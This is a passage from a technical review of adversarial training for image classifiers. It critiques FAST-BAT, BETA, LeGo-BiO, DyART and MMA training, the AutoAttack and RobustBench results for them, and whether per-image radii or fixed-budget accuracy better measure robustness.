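$$\frac1\lambda\sum_{i\ \text{unclipped}}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta_i}\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta_i}=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{i\ \text{unclipped}}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta_i}\Big)^2,$$

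with the perturbation and the set of unclipped pixels held fixed. A descent step on this term shrinks the input-gradient. In other words, FAST-BAT adds a gradient penalty to single-step training, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of explicit robust regularisation.

They also set a separate learning rate for the response term, equal to $0.1\lambda$ times the ordinary one. At a budget of 8/255, $\lambda$ is 0.051, so the term enters the update at about 0.5% of the strength given by the chain rule. This is equivalent to adding 0.05 times the sum of squared gradients to the loss. That may well be a good penalty, but its strength is tuned rather than derived from the bi-level problem.

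### How much FAST-BAT gains

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same budget in training and testing. FAST-AT-GA adds an explicit penalty to FAST-AT to keep input gradients aligned across the perturbation ball.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
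| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 61.4 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43 | 47.05 | 61.55 | 22.99 | 365 |

At 8/255, FAST-BAT is 3.3 points more robust than FAST-AT and takes 2.7 times as long. The difference in robustness is larger at 16/255, where FAST-AT undergoes catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Seven-step PGD is the most robust at both budgets. It needs about four times as many passes as FAST-AT but took almost 16 times as long, so the implementations may not have been equally efficient.

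On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the gain was smaller. FAST-BAT scored 44.64% under PGD and FAST-AT scored 43.43%.

It is not clear how much of the gain comes from the response term. FAST-BAT takes an extra gradient step to find its starting point $z$. An extra attack step alone does not explain the gain, since two-step PGD training scored only 41.73% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The starting point matters a great deal. At 16/255, the default gave 27.69% under PGD, and three alternatives gave between 16.5% and 21.25%.

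Zhang and colleagues do vary the learning rate of the response term, but three of their four results are identical to those from the test that varies $\lambda$, so the two settings seem to have changed together. Their tables don't include a run of FAST-BAT with that learning rate at zero, which would settle the question.

### BETA: an attack on the logit margin

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, separate the two losses for a different reason. The cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The defender can limit the error by minimising this bound, but an attack that maximises it can fail to find perturbations that cause errors.

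The paper's appendix gives an example. At the point $(u,v)$, the three classes have scores $-v$, $-u$ and $u$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is the true one, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.8. The cross-entropy is highest at the perturbation $(0,0.8)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. The perturbation $(0.57,0.57)$ gives scores of 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is lower (0.92 against 0.97). The smallest successful perturbation has norm 0.71, so even a perfect attack on the cross-entropy misses an error within the budget.

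BETA, the "best targeted attack", therefore minimises the logit margin. For each wrong class $j$, it searches separately for the perturbation within the budget that maximises $z_j-z_y$, then keeps the one with the largest value. If that value is positive, the network misclassifies the perturbed input. If it is not positive and the searches are perfect, no error exists within the budget. The defender then reduces the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation.

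This brings the lower level close to the radius problem, because BETA's objective is the logit margin that the min-radius form uses as its constraint.

Robey and colleagues object that FAST-BAT is not strictly bi-level, because its lower level depends on the starting point $z$ as well as the weights. But BETA's own weight update is incomplete by the same standard, because it holds the perturbation fixed. Danskin's theorem does not justify this when the two levels optimise different functions.

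In the example, suppose the third class has the score $wu$, with $w=1$. With the perturbation held fixed, raising $w$ increases the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.257. Raising $w$ also turns the best perturbation towards the $u$ axis, which lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.083. BETA's update omits this second effect, so it overstates the true derivative, 0.174, by almost half. With only two classes the problem disappears, because the cross-entropy depends only on the logit margin, so the same perturbation is best for both.

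### BETA and robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a drop in robust test accuracy late in training, typically after the first cut in the learning rate. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested each model's last checkpoint and the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent.

| Training | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
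|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps, BETA training loses almost no accuracy under attack between the best and last checkpoints. PGD training loses 6.5 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. This is a little odd, because APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet the last PGD-trained checkpoint is more accurate under APGD than under PGD. At the best checkpoint, the two training methods are equally robust under APGD. BETA seems to help more by removing the need for early stopping than by raising the best achievable robustness.

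Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong loss for the attack. The experiment can't establish this, because BETA also uses much more computation. With ten classes it runs nine searches per image, so ten-step BETA takes about 90 forward and backward passes, while ten-step PGD takes 10. PGD training with nine restarts would use the old loss with the same amount of computation, so it would be a fairer baseline. With 100 classes, ten-step BETA would need 990 passes.

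The attack is more convincing as a test of finished models. On nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 30-step BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack and was about five times as fast on average. A version of APGD that also targets individual classes did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model, so most of the benefit probably comes from searching class by class.

Robey and colleagues also describe a smoother method that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives the most weight to those with the lowest logit margins. Training on the radius could use the same idea when pieces of the boundary with two different classes are almost equally near. An update based on both perturbations would push both pieces back, whereas the exact radius gradient pushes back only the nearer one.

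### A convergence proof for two-layer networks

The lower bound on the classification error that Mianjy and Arora use as their attack loss is a reflection of the training loss about the origin. For the two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the reflection is

$$-\log(1+e^{m}).$$

For two classes, both functions rise as the logit margin $m$ falls, so a perfect attack would find the same perturbation with either.

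The reflection changes the slope that the attack follows. At a logit margin of 10, the slope has magnitude 0.00005 for cross-entropy and almost 1 for the reflected loss. An ordinary gradient attack on a confident prediction barely moves with cross-entropy but makes normal progress with the reflected loss. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in PGD with cross-entropy, and it helps to explain why the reflected loss makes a convergence proof possible.

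Besides the guarantee for the inner PGD attack, Mianjy and Arora bound the number of iterations the whole training procedure needs. The bound holds for two-layer networks of any width and any initial weights, provided the data are linearly separable. This is a strong condition, since a linear classifier could already classify such data perfectly. The proof also assumes a fixed budget, so it gives no guarantee for a search for the smallest perturbation.

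### What changes when the constraint contains the weights

In all three methods, a weight update does not change the set of allowed perturbations. This is why a clipped pixel in FAST-BAT has a derivative of zero, and why the response term is zero at an exact solution when the losses are opposites. In the radius problem, a weight update moves the boundary, so the response term supplies the entire gradient of the radius.

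One could still borrow FAST-BAT's linearisation by applying it to the constraint instead of the loss. Take a trial perturbation $z$, replace the logit margin by its linear approximation around $x+z$, with gradient $g$ at that point, and find the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the approximation to zero. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, its size is

$$r_z(\theta)=\frac{m(x+z,y;\theta)-g^\top z}{\|g\|_2}.$$

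At $z=0$, $r_z$ is the linearised radius, with the same weaknesses. It becomes very accurate when $z$ is close to the nearest boundary point. In the earlier example with logit margin $2-u-v^2$ and the input at the origin, the estimate is 2 at $z=0$ and 1.3231 at $z=(0.5,1.2)$, compared with a true radius of 1.3229. Differentiating $r_z$ with respect to the weights generally introduces mixed second derivatives, but these cancel at the nearest boundary point, leaving the usual radius gradient. The formula would therefore be most useful for correcting the estimated radius when a search stops slightly early.

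### General solvers for coupled constraints

A lower-level constraint is coupled when it contains the upper-level variables. Neither of the two recent approaches mentioned earlier fits the radius problem well. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) needs linear constraints, and the value-function reformulation in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) has trouble at the kinks where two boundary points are equally close to the input.

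Penalty methods are another option. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, describe a family of methods that turn the lower level's optimality into a penalty and then need only first derivatives. Suppose the lower level finds the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation but the upper level has some other cost $F(\delta)$, such as one based on the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ size. A penalty version of the upper-level cost would be

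$$\min_{\delta:\;m(x+\delta,y;\theta)\le0}\big[F(\delta)+\gamma\|\delta\|_2\big]-\gamma\,r(x,y;\theta).$$

A large $\gamma$ forces the perturbation in the first term to be almost the smallest one. Each training step would need two searches, one for each term, and could then calculate the weight gradient without second derivatives. But $\gamma$ also multiplies the search errors. If $\gamma$ is 100 and the solver overestimates the radius by 0.01, the objective is off by 1.

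When the upper-level objective depends only on the radius, a single search and first derivatives are enough, so all this is unnecessary. That may be why there seems to be no published test of a general coupled-constraint solver on a minimum-perturbation lower level. The standard convergence proofs would not cover such a test, since many of them assume a strongly convex lower level.

### LeGo-BiO: the attack as a black box

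Qiu and colleagues propose a solver, LeGo-BiO, for cases where the upper level receives the lower level's answer but has no access to its objective, gradients or solution procedure. In adversarial training, this means the defender receives perturbations from an attack it can't inspect.

LeGo-BiO estimates the response derivative by finite differences. It changes a single weight $\theta_j$ by a small amount $s_j$, runs the attack again, and divides the change in the returned perturbation $\bar\delta$ by $s_j$:

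$$\frac{d\bar\delta}{d\theta_j}\approx\frac{\bar\delta(\theta+s_je_j)-\bar\delta(\theta)}{s_j},$$

where $e_j$ selects the $j$-th weight. Multiplying this estimate by the loss's input-gradient gives the response term for that weight, and ordinary backpropagation gives the direct term. One sweep over all the weights takes one attack per weight, plus one for the starting point.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a PreActResNet-18, which has 11,172,170 weights. If an attack on one batch took a hundredth of a second, a single sweep would take 31 hours. They acknowledge that the full method best suits problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables, and leave sampling a few random weights at a time to future work. They do not explain in their experimental details how the CIFAR-10 run avoided taking this long.

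With a budget of 10/255, LeGo-BiO reached 77.18% accuracy on clean images and 39.08% under 50-step PGD. FAST-BAT reached 76.04% and 39.84%, and FAST-AT reached 73.34% and 32.56%. The comparison favours LeGo-BiO in at least one respect, because its step size rose and fell during training while the other methods kept theirs constant, and Zhang and colleagues list a cyclic learning rate among the tricks that FAST-AT depends on. The comparison also omits ordinary PGD training, which would use the same attack without the response term.

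That baseline matters because both levels use the cross-entropy with opposite signs, so the response term should be zero if the attack is good. LeGo-BiO would then run millions of attacks to estimate a term that is zero. In practice its estimate may be large, because PGD for $\ell_\infty$ normally takes signed steps. A tiny weight change then leaves most pixels unchanged but may flip a few from one end of their range to the other. At this budget a flipped pixel moves by 20/255, and dividing that by a weight change of 0.0001 gives a derivative of about 784.

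The convergence theorem does not help much at this scale. It assumes that the lower level has a unique solution and that the attack responds smoothly to the weights. Its error bound contains the number of weights multiplied by the mean squared error of the returned perturbations. With 11 million weights and an error of 0.01 in each perturbation, that product is about 1,100. The method is far more practical in the paper's experiment on fine-tuning a language model. The only upper-level variables there are the weights given to two groups of training data, so a sweep takes three fine-tuning runs.

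LeGo-BiO could be run on the radius problem with a minimum-norm attack as the black box, but there would be little reason to. The radius gradient does not depend on how the attack found the nearest boundary point, or on whether the defender can inspect the attack. One search therefore gives the derivatives for all 11 million weights, provided it finds the nearest point.

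## What the methods achieve when measured alike

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from different networks under different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Xu and colleagues' comparison for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) comes closest to a fair test. They used eight methods to train the same wide residual network, with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, and ran AutoAttack on each trained network at five $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They used early stopping and weight averaging with every method.

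### Eight methods under AutoAttack

Besides PGD training and TRADES, the fixed-budget methods include MART, which treats misclassified images separately, and AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images. GAIRAT and MAIL also fix the budget but give more weight to images that seem close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT measures closeness by the number of PGD steps needed to cause an error, and MAIL by the logit margin. MAIL runs on top of TRADES here.

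The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with budgets in units of 1/255. The last column is an estimate of the mean radius capped at 16, obtained by joining the accuracies with straight lines.

| Training | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Mean radius, capped at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 | 8.34 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 | 8.57 |
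| MART | 83.37 | 76.58 | 70.19 | 52.91 | 35.16 | 18.80 | 8.37 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 78.33 | 70.82 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 | 8.51 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 | 6.78 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 | 8.07 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 | 7.34 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 | 8.62 |

DyART has the highest robust accuracy at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and TRADES has the highest at 12/255 and 16/255. The margins are small. At 8/255, DyART leads TRADES by 0.41 points, or about 41 of the 10,000 test images. DyART leads by less than 1% on the capped mean radius, the measure closest to what it trains on.

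DyART's advantage over TRADES is clearer on clean images, where it scores 2.6 points higher. PGD training matches DyART on clean images but is 4.7 points less robust at 16/255.

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training does much worse. It is 9 points behind PGD training at 8/255 and also behind at every other budget. Ding and colleagues had found MMA training well ahead of PGD training at 16/255. Xu and colleagues used a larger network as well as a stronger attack, so the attack may not explain the whole reversal.

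GAIRAT weights images by the number of PGD steps, a poor estimate of the radius. This lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by 15 points compared with plain PGD training.

### How much the settings matter

Xu and colleagues ran this comparison, which includes their own method, DyART, and say they chose each method's hyperparameters for robust accuracy at 8/255. The columns for 12 and 16 therefore show performance at budgets the methods were not tuned for. With a cut-off of 20/255 instead of 16/255 and equal weights for all images below it, DyART scores 24.80% at 16/255 and 54.82% at 8/255. This version beats TRADES at all three larger budgets, with clean accuracy 0.7 points lower. But TRADES might also improve at 16/255 if trained with a larger budget, and the comparison does not include such a run.

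The paper reports 12 settings of DyART for this network and one for each of the other methods. At 8/255, the DyART settings score between 53.50% and 54.82%, and six of them beat TRADES. DyART's lead at that budget therefore depends on which setting is used.

Details unrelated to the radius have a larger effect. In a second set of runs, Xu and colleagues used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation and trained for half as many epochs. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 53.20% to 46.27% for PGD training. It also fell for TRADES, to 49.29%, and for DyART, to 50.03%.

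These runs also combined TRADES with friendly adversarial training, which produces smaller perturbations by stopping each attack soon after it succeeds. Compared with TRADES alone, the combination raised clean accuracy from 84.67% to 86.58% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.29% to 48.07% at 8/255, and from 16.42% to 13.22% at 16/255.

DyART also takes more time. On a ResNet-18 with batches of 128, one training step took 1,171 milliseconds with DyART, 573 with TRADES and 531 with PGD training. Halving DyART's search to 10 iterations reduced its time to 743 milliseconds. The accuracy comparison does not adjust for this, so TRADES had about half the computation per step.

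### Tiny ImageNet

Xu and colleagues used four of the methods to train a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Budgets are again in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.09 | 30.18 | 16.46 | 3.05 |
| TRADES | 46.68 | 29.85 | 16.76 | 4.43 |
| MART | 45.51 | 29.15 | 17.79 | 5.31 |
| DyART | 49.71 | 30.69 | 18.02 | 5.65 |

DyART is best in every column, but it leads MART by only 0.23 points at 8/255, where just five of the paper's 12 DyART settings beat MART. As on CIFAR-10, the larger gain is in clean accuracy, where DyART is 4.2 points ahead of MART. These results are better evidence for DyART than the CIFAR-10 ones because here it still leads at the larger budgets.

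### Why MMA's published accuracy fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network that Ding and colleagues had reported as 47.18% robust at 8/255, and measured a robust accuracy of 41.44%. They also tested several other networks from earlier sections. The table gives each network's robust accuracy as originally reported, under two of AutoAttack's component attacks, and under the full suite. Targeted APGD runs a separate search towards each of nine wrong classes.

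| Training | Norm and budget | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 41.44 |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| Level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.22 |
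| MMA | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 66.18 | 66.21 | 66.09 | 66.09 |
| DDN training | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 67.6 | 66.59 | 66.44 | 66.44 |

MMA's accuracy falls sharply when the attack searches class by class, but not when the attack only improves its step sizes or changes its loss. APGD with cross-entropy leaves the network at 50.12%, almost the same as the 50.20% that Ding and colleagues measured with their own white-box attacks. An untargeted APGD with a ratio of logit differences as its loss leaves it at 50.26%. Searching class by class with a similar loss lowers the figure to 41.74%. The same change lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.75 points.

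MMA training itself may cause this weakness. Its inner search runs untargeted PGD, so training moves the errors that this attack finds farther from the input, but may leave closer errors in other classes. This can't be the full explanation, because DyART's search doesn't target individual classes either, yet it performs well under AutoAttack.

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, MMA's robust accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, while DDN training's fell by about a point, to 66.44%. In the same evaluation, Rice and colleagues' PGD training with early stopping scored 67.68%. This is a fairer baseline for DDN training than the network in the original paper, and against it DDN training no longer leads.

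The level-set network's very large scores make the cross-entropy attack ineffective. Used alone, that attack would have put the network's robust accuracy at nearly 80%, about twice the figure under the full suite of attacks.

### Which parts of DyART matter

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares DyART with the simpler method of Elsayed and colleagues, which maximises the linearised radius. It also adds parts of DyART to the simpler method to find out which ones improve robustness. All the networks are VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging or generated images. The table gives percentage accuracies at 8/255 for the run of each kind that was most accurate under APGD with cross-entropy.

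| Training | Clean | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearised radius | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Only DyART has any real robustness. The 49.26% in the fourth row is probably an artefact of how the simpler method calculates its weight update. The method treats the divisor in the linearised radius as a constant, which pushes training towards larger scores, and very large scores can make APGD with cross-entropy fail, as they did on the level-set network. A larger $\lambda$ would strengthen that push. The study includes no check on the size of the scores, but dividing them by a constant before the attack would test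 this explanation.

The study concludes that a burn-in period and an exponential cost help, that a more accurate estimate of the radius does not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient helps greatly. The evidence for the burn-in period and the exponential cost comes from the APGD column, and nearly all of those gains disappear under AutoAttack. The runs with FAB did not use the exact gradient, so they don't show whether a more accurate radius would help when combined with it.

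The conclusion about the gradient has the best support. DyART is the only method in the table that uses the exact gradient and the only one that remains robust under AutoAttack, and the conclusion also agrees with the theory. But no run combines FAB, the soft boundary and the large $\lambda$ with the incorrect gradient, so DyART's success could partly come from that combination.

DyART was also sensitive to its training settings. The sweep varied only the learning rate and batch size, yet the DyART run with the highest clean accuracy (84.89%) scored 0.01% under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues also warn that DyART sometimes fails to train if the learning rate is too small during burn-in. The study that ran the sweep has no fixed-budget baseline, so it does not show whether 33.24% is a good result for a VGG-16 or whether PGD training would have lost as much clean accuracy.

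### Extra data, larger networks and the leaderboard

Xu and colleagues also trained DyART with 10 million additional images generated by a diffusion model. The network reached 93.69% accuracy on clean images and 63.89% under AutoAttack at 8/255, gains of 8 and 9 points. At 16/255 the gain was only 2 points. They report no fixed-budget run with the same images, so this result shows the value of the data and not of the radius objective.

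RobustBench results allow a rough comparison. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 entries as of March 2026, including DyART at 63.89%. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues scored 63.38% on the same architecture using fixed-budget training with generated images, and 66.10% with a larger network. DyART's half-point lead over the 63.38% result could easily come from the newer image generator that Xu and colleagues used. On the other hand, they trained for fewer epochs than the work whose recipe they followed and did not retune DyART for the extra data.

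*Does simple trump complex?* describes DyART as near the state of the art on RobustBench, but that is no longer true. The best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, 11 points above DyART. The gap is weak evidence about how well training on the radius works, because extra data alone raised DyART's robust accuracy by 9 points, and Gowal and colleagues gained almost 3 from a larger network. In the controlled comparison, the four best methods differ by only 1.5 points at 8/255.

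A figure in Bunzel's paper shows robust accuracies from 26% to 64% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The best ImageNet model may score higher, because the figure's range for CIFAR-10 also ends at 64%, although the best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28%. Xu and colleagues did not test DyART on ImageNet, and their Tiny ImageNet results do not show how it would scale.

### Accuracy at one budget or the distribution of radii

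Liang and colleagues propose judging a network by the radii of individual images instead of its accuracy at one budget. They argue partly that the usual budgets are arbitrary, since many other values would also keep the true label the same.

A badly chosen budget can make robust accuracy useless as a measure. Earlier work had set a budget of 0.5 for a perceptual distance, which compares images by their features in a neural network. Liang and colleagues estimated the radii of 85 images from ImageNet-100, and all were far below 0.5. Their solver, PWCF, found an error within the budget for all 5,000 validation images, so the true robust accuracy was zero. One of the earlier attacks succeeded on only 38.5% of the images, which would have put robust accuracy at 61.5%.

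They also object that a model can be ahead at one budget and behind at another. In the CIFAR-10 results above, for example, PGD training beats TRADES at 2/255 and 4/255 but loses at 8/255 and beyond. Liang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may be the same effect, with some models strongest at small budgets and others at large ones.

Finally, they argue that a robust accuracy measured with one solver can be too high, because many different perturbations within a large budget can cause an error and each solver tends to find its own kind. On ImageNet-100 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.7, the best single combination of solver and loss left 42.44% of images correctly classified, and all the combinations together left 40.46%. The smallest perturbations of an image, however, all have the same size, so it does not matter which one a solver finds. This holds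 only for exact solutions, since a solver that stops at a larger perturbation overestimates the radius.

The main objection to using radii is that a search gives only an upper bound on each one. Robust accuracy is also an upper bound, even when measured with AutoAttack, since Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. But robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack within the budget succeeds on each image, so it is less sensitive to small errors. If a solver overestimated every radius by 5%, the mean radius would be 5% too high. At a budget of 8/255, the error would affect only images with true radii between about 7.6/255 and 8/255. For the TRADES network above, that would add about 1.6 points to the robust accuracy, or 3% of its value. Even this smaller error is about four times DyART's lead over TRADES, so neither measure could separate the two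 methods unless the solver made similar errors on both.

Fixed budgets also make results easier to check. Anyone with a better attack can test a claim that a network withstands perturbations of 8/255 on a given image, and a single successful perturbation refutes it. Croce and Hein could correct MMA's figure because Ding and colleagues had reported one at a standard budget. A mean radius is harder to compare across papers because it depends on the solver and on any cap.

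Robust accuracy at every budget contains the same information as the distribution of radii, and testing at five budgets gives a coarse version of it. An evaluation could also save the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds for each image. This would give the whole curve of accuracy against budget, including the accuracy at 8/255 needed for a leaderboard, and a later attack could correct the curve one image at a time.
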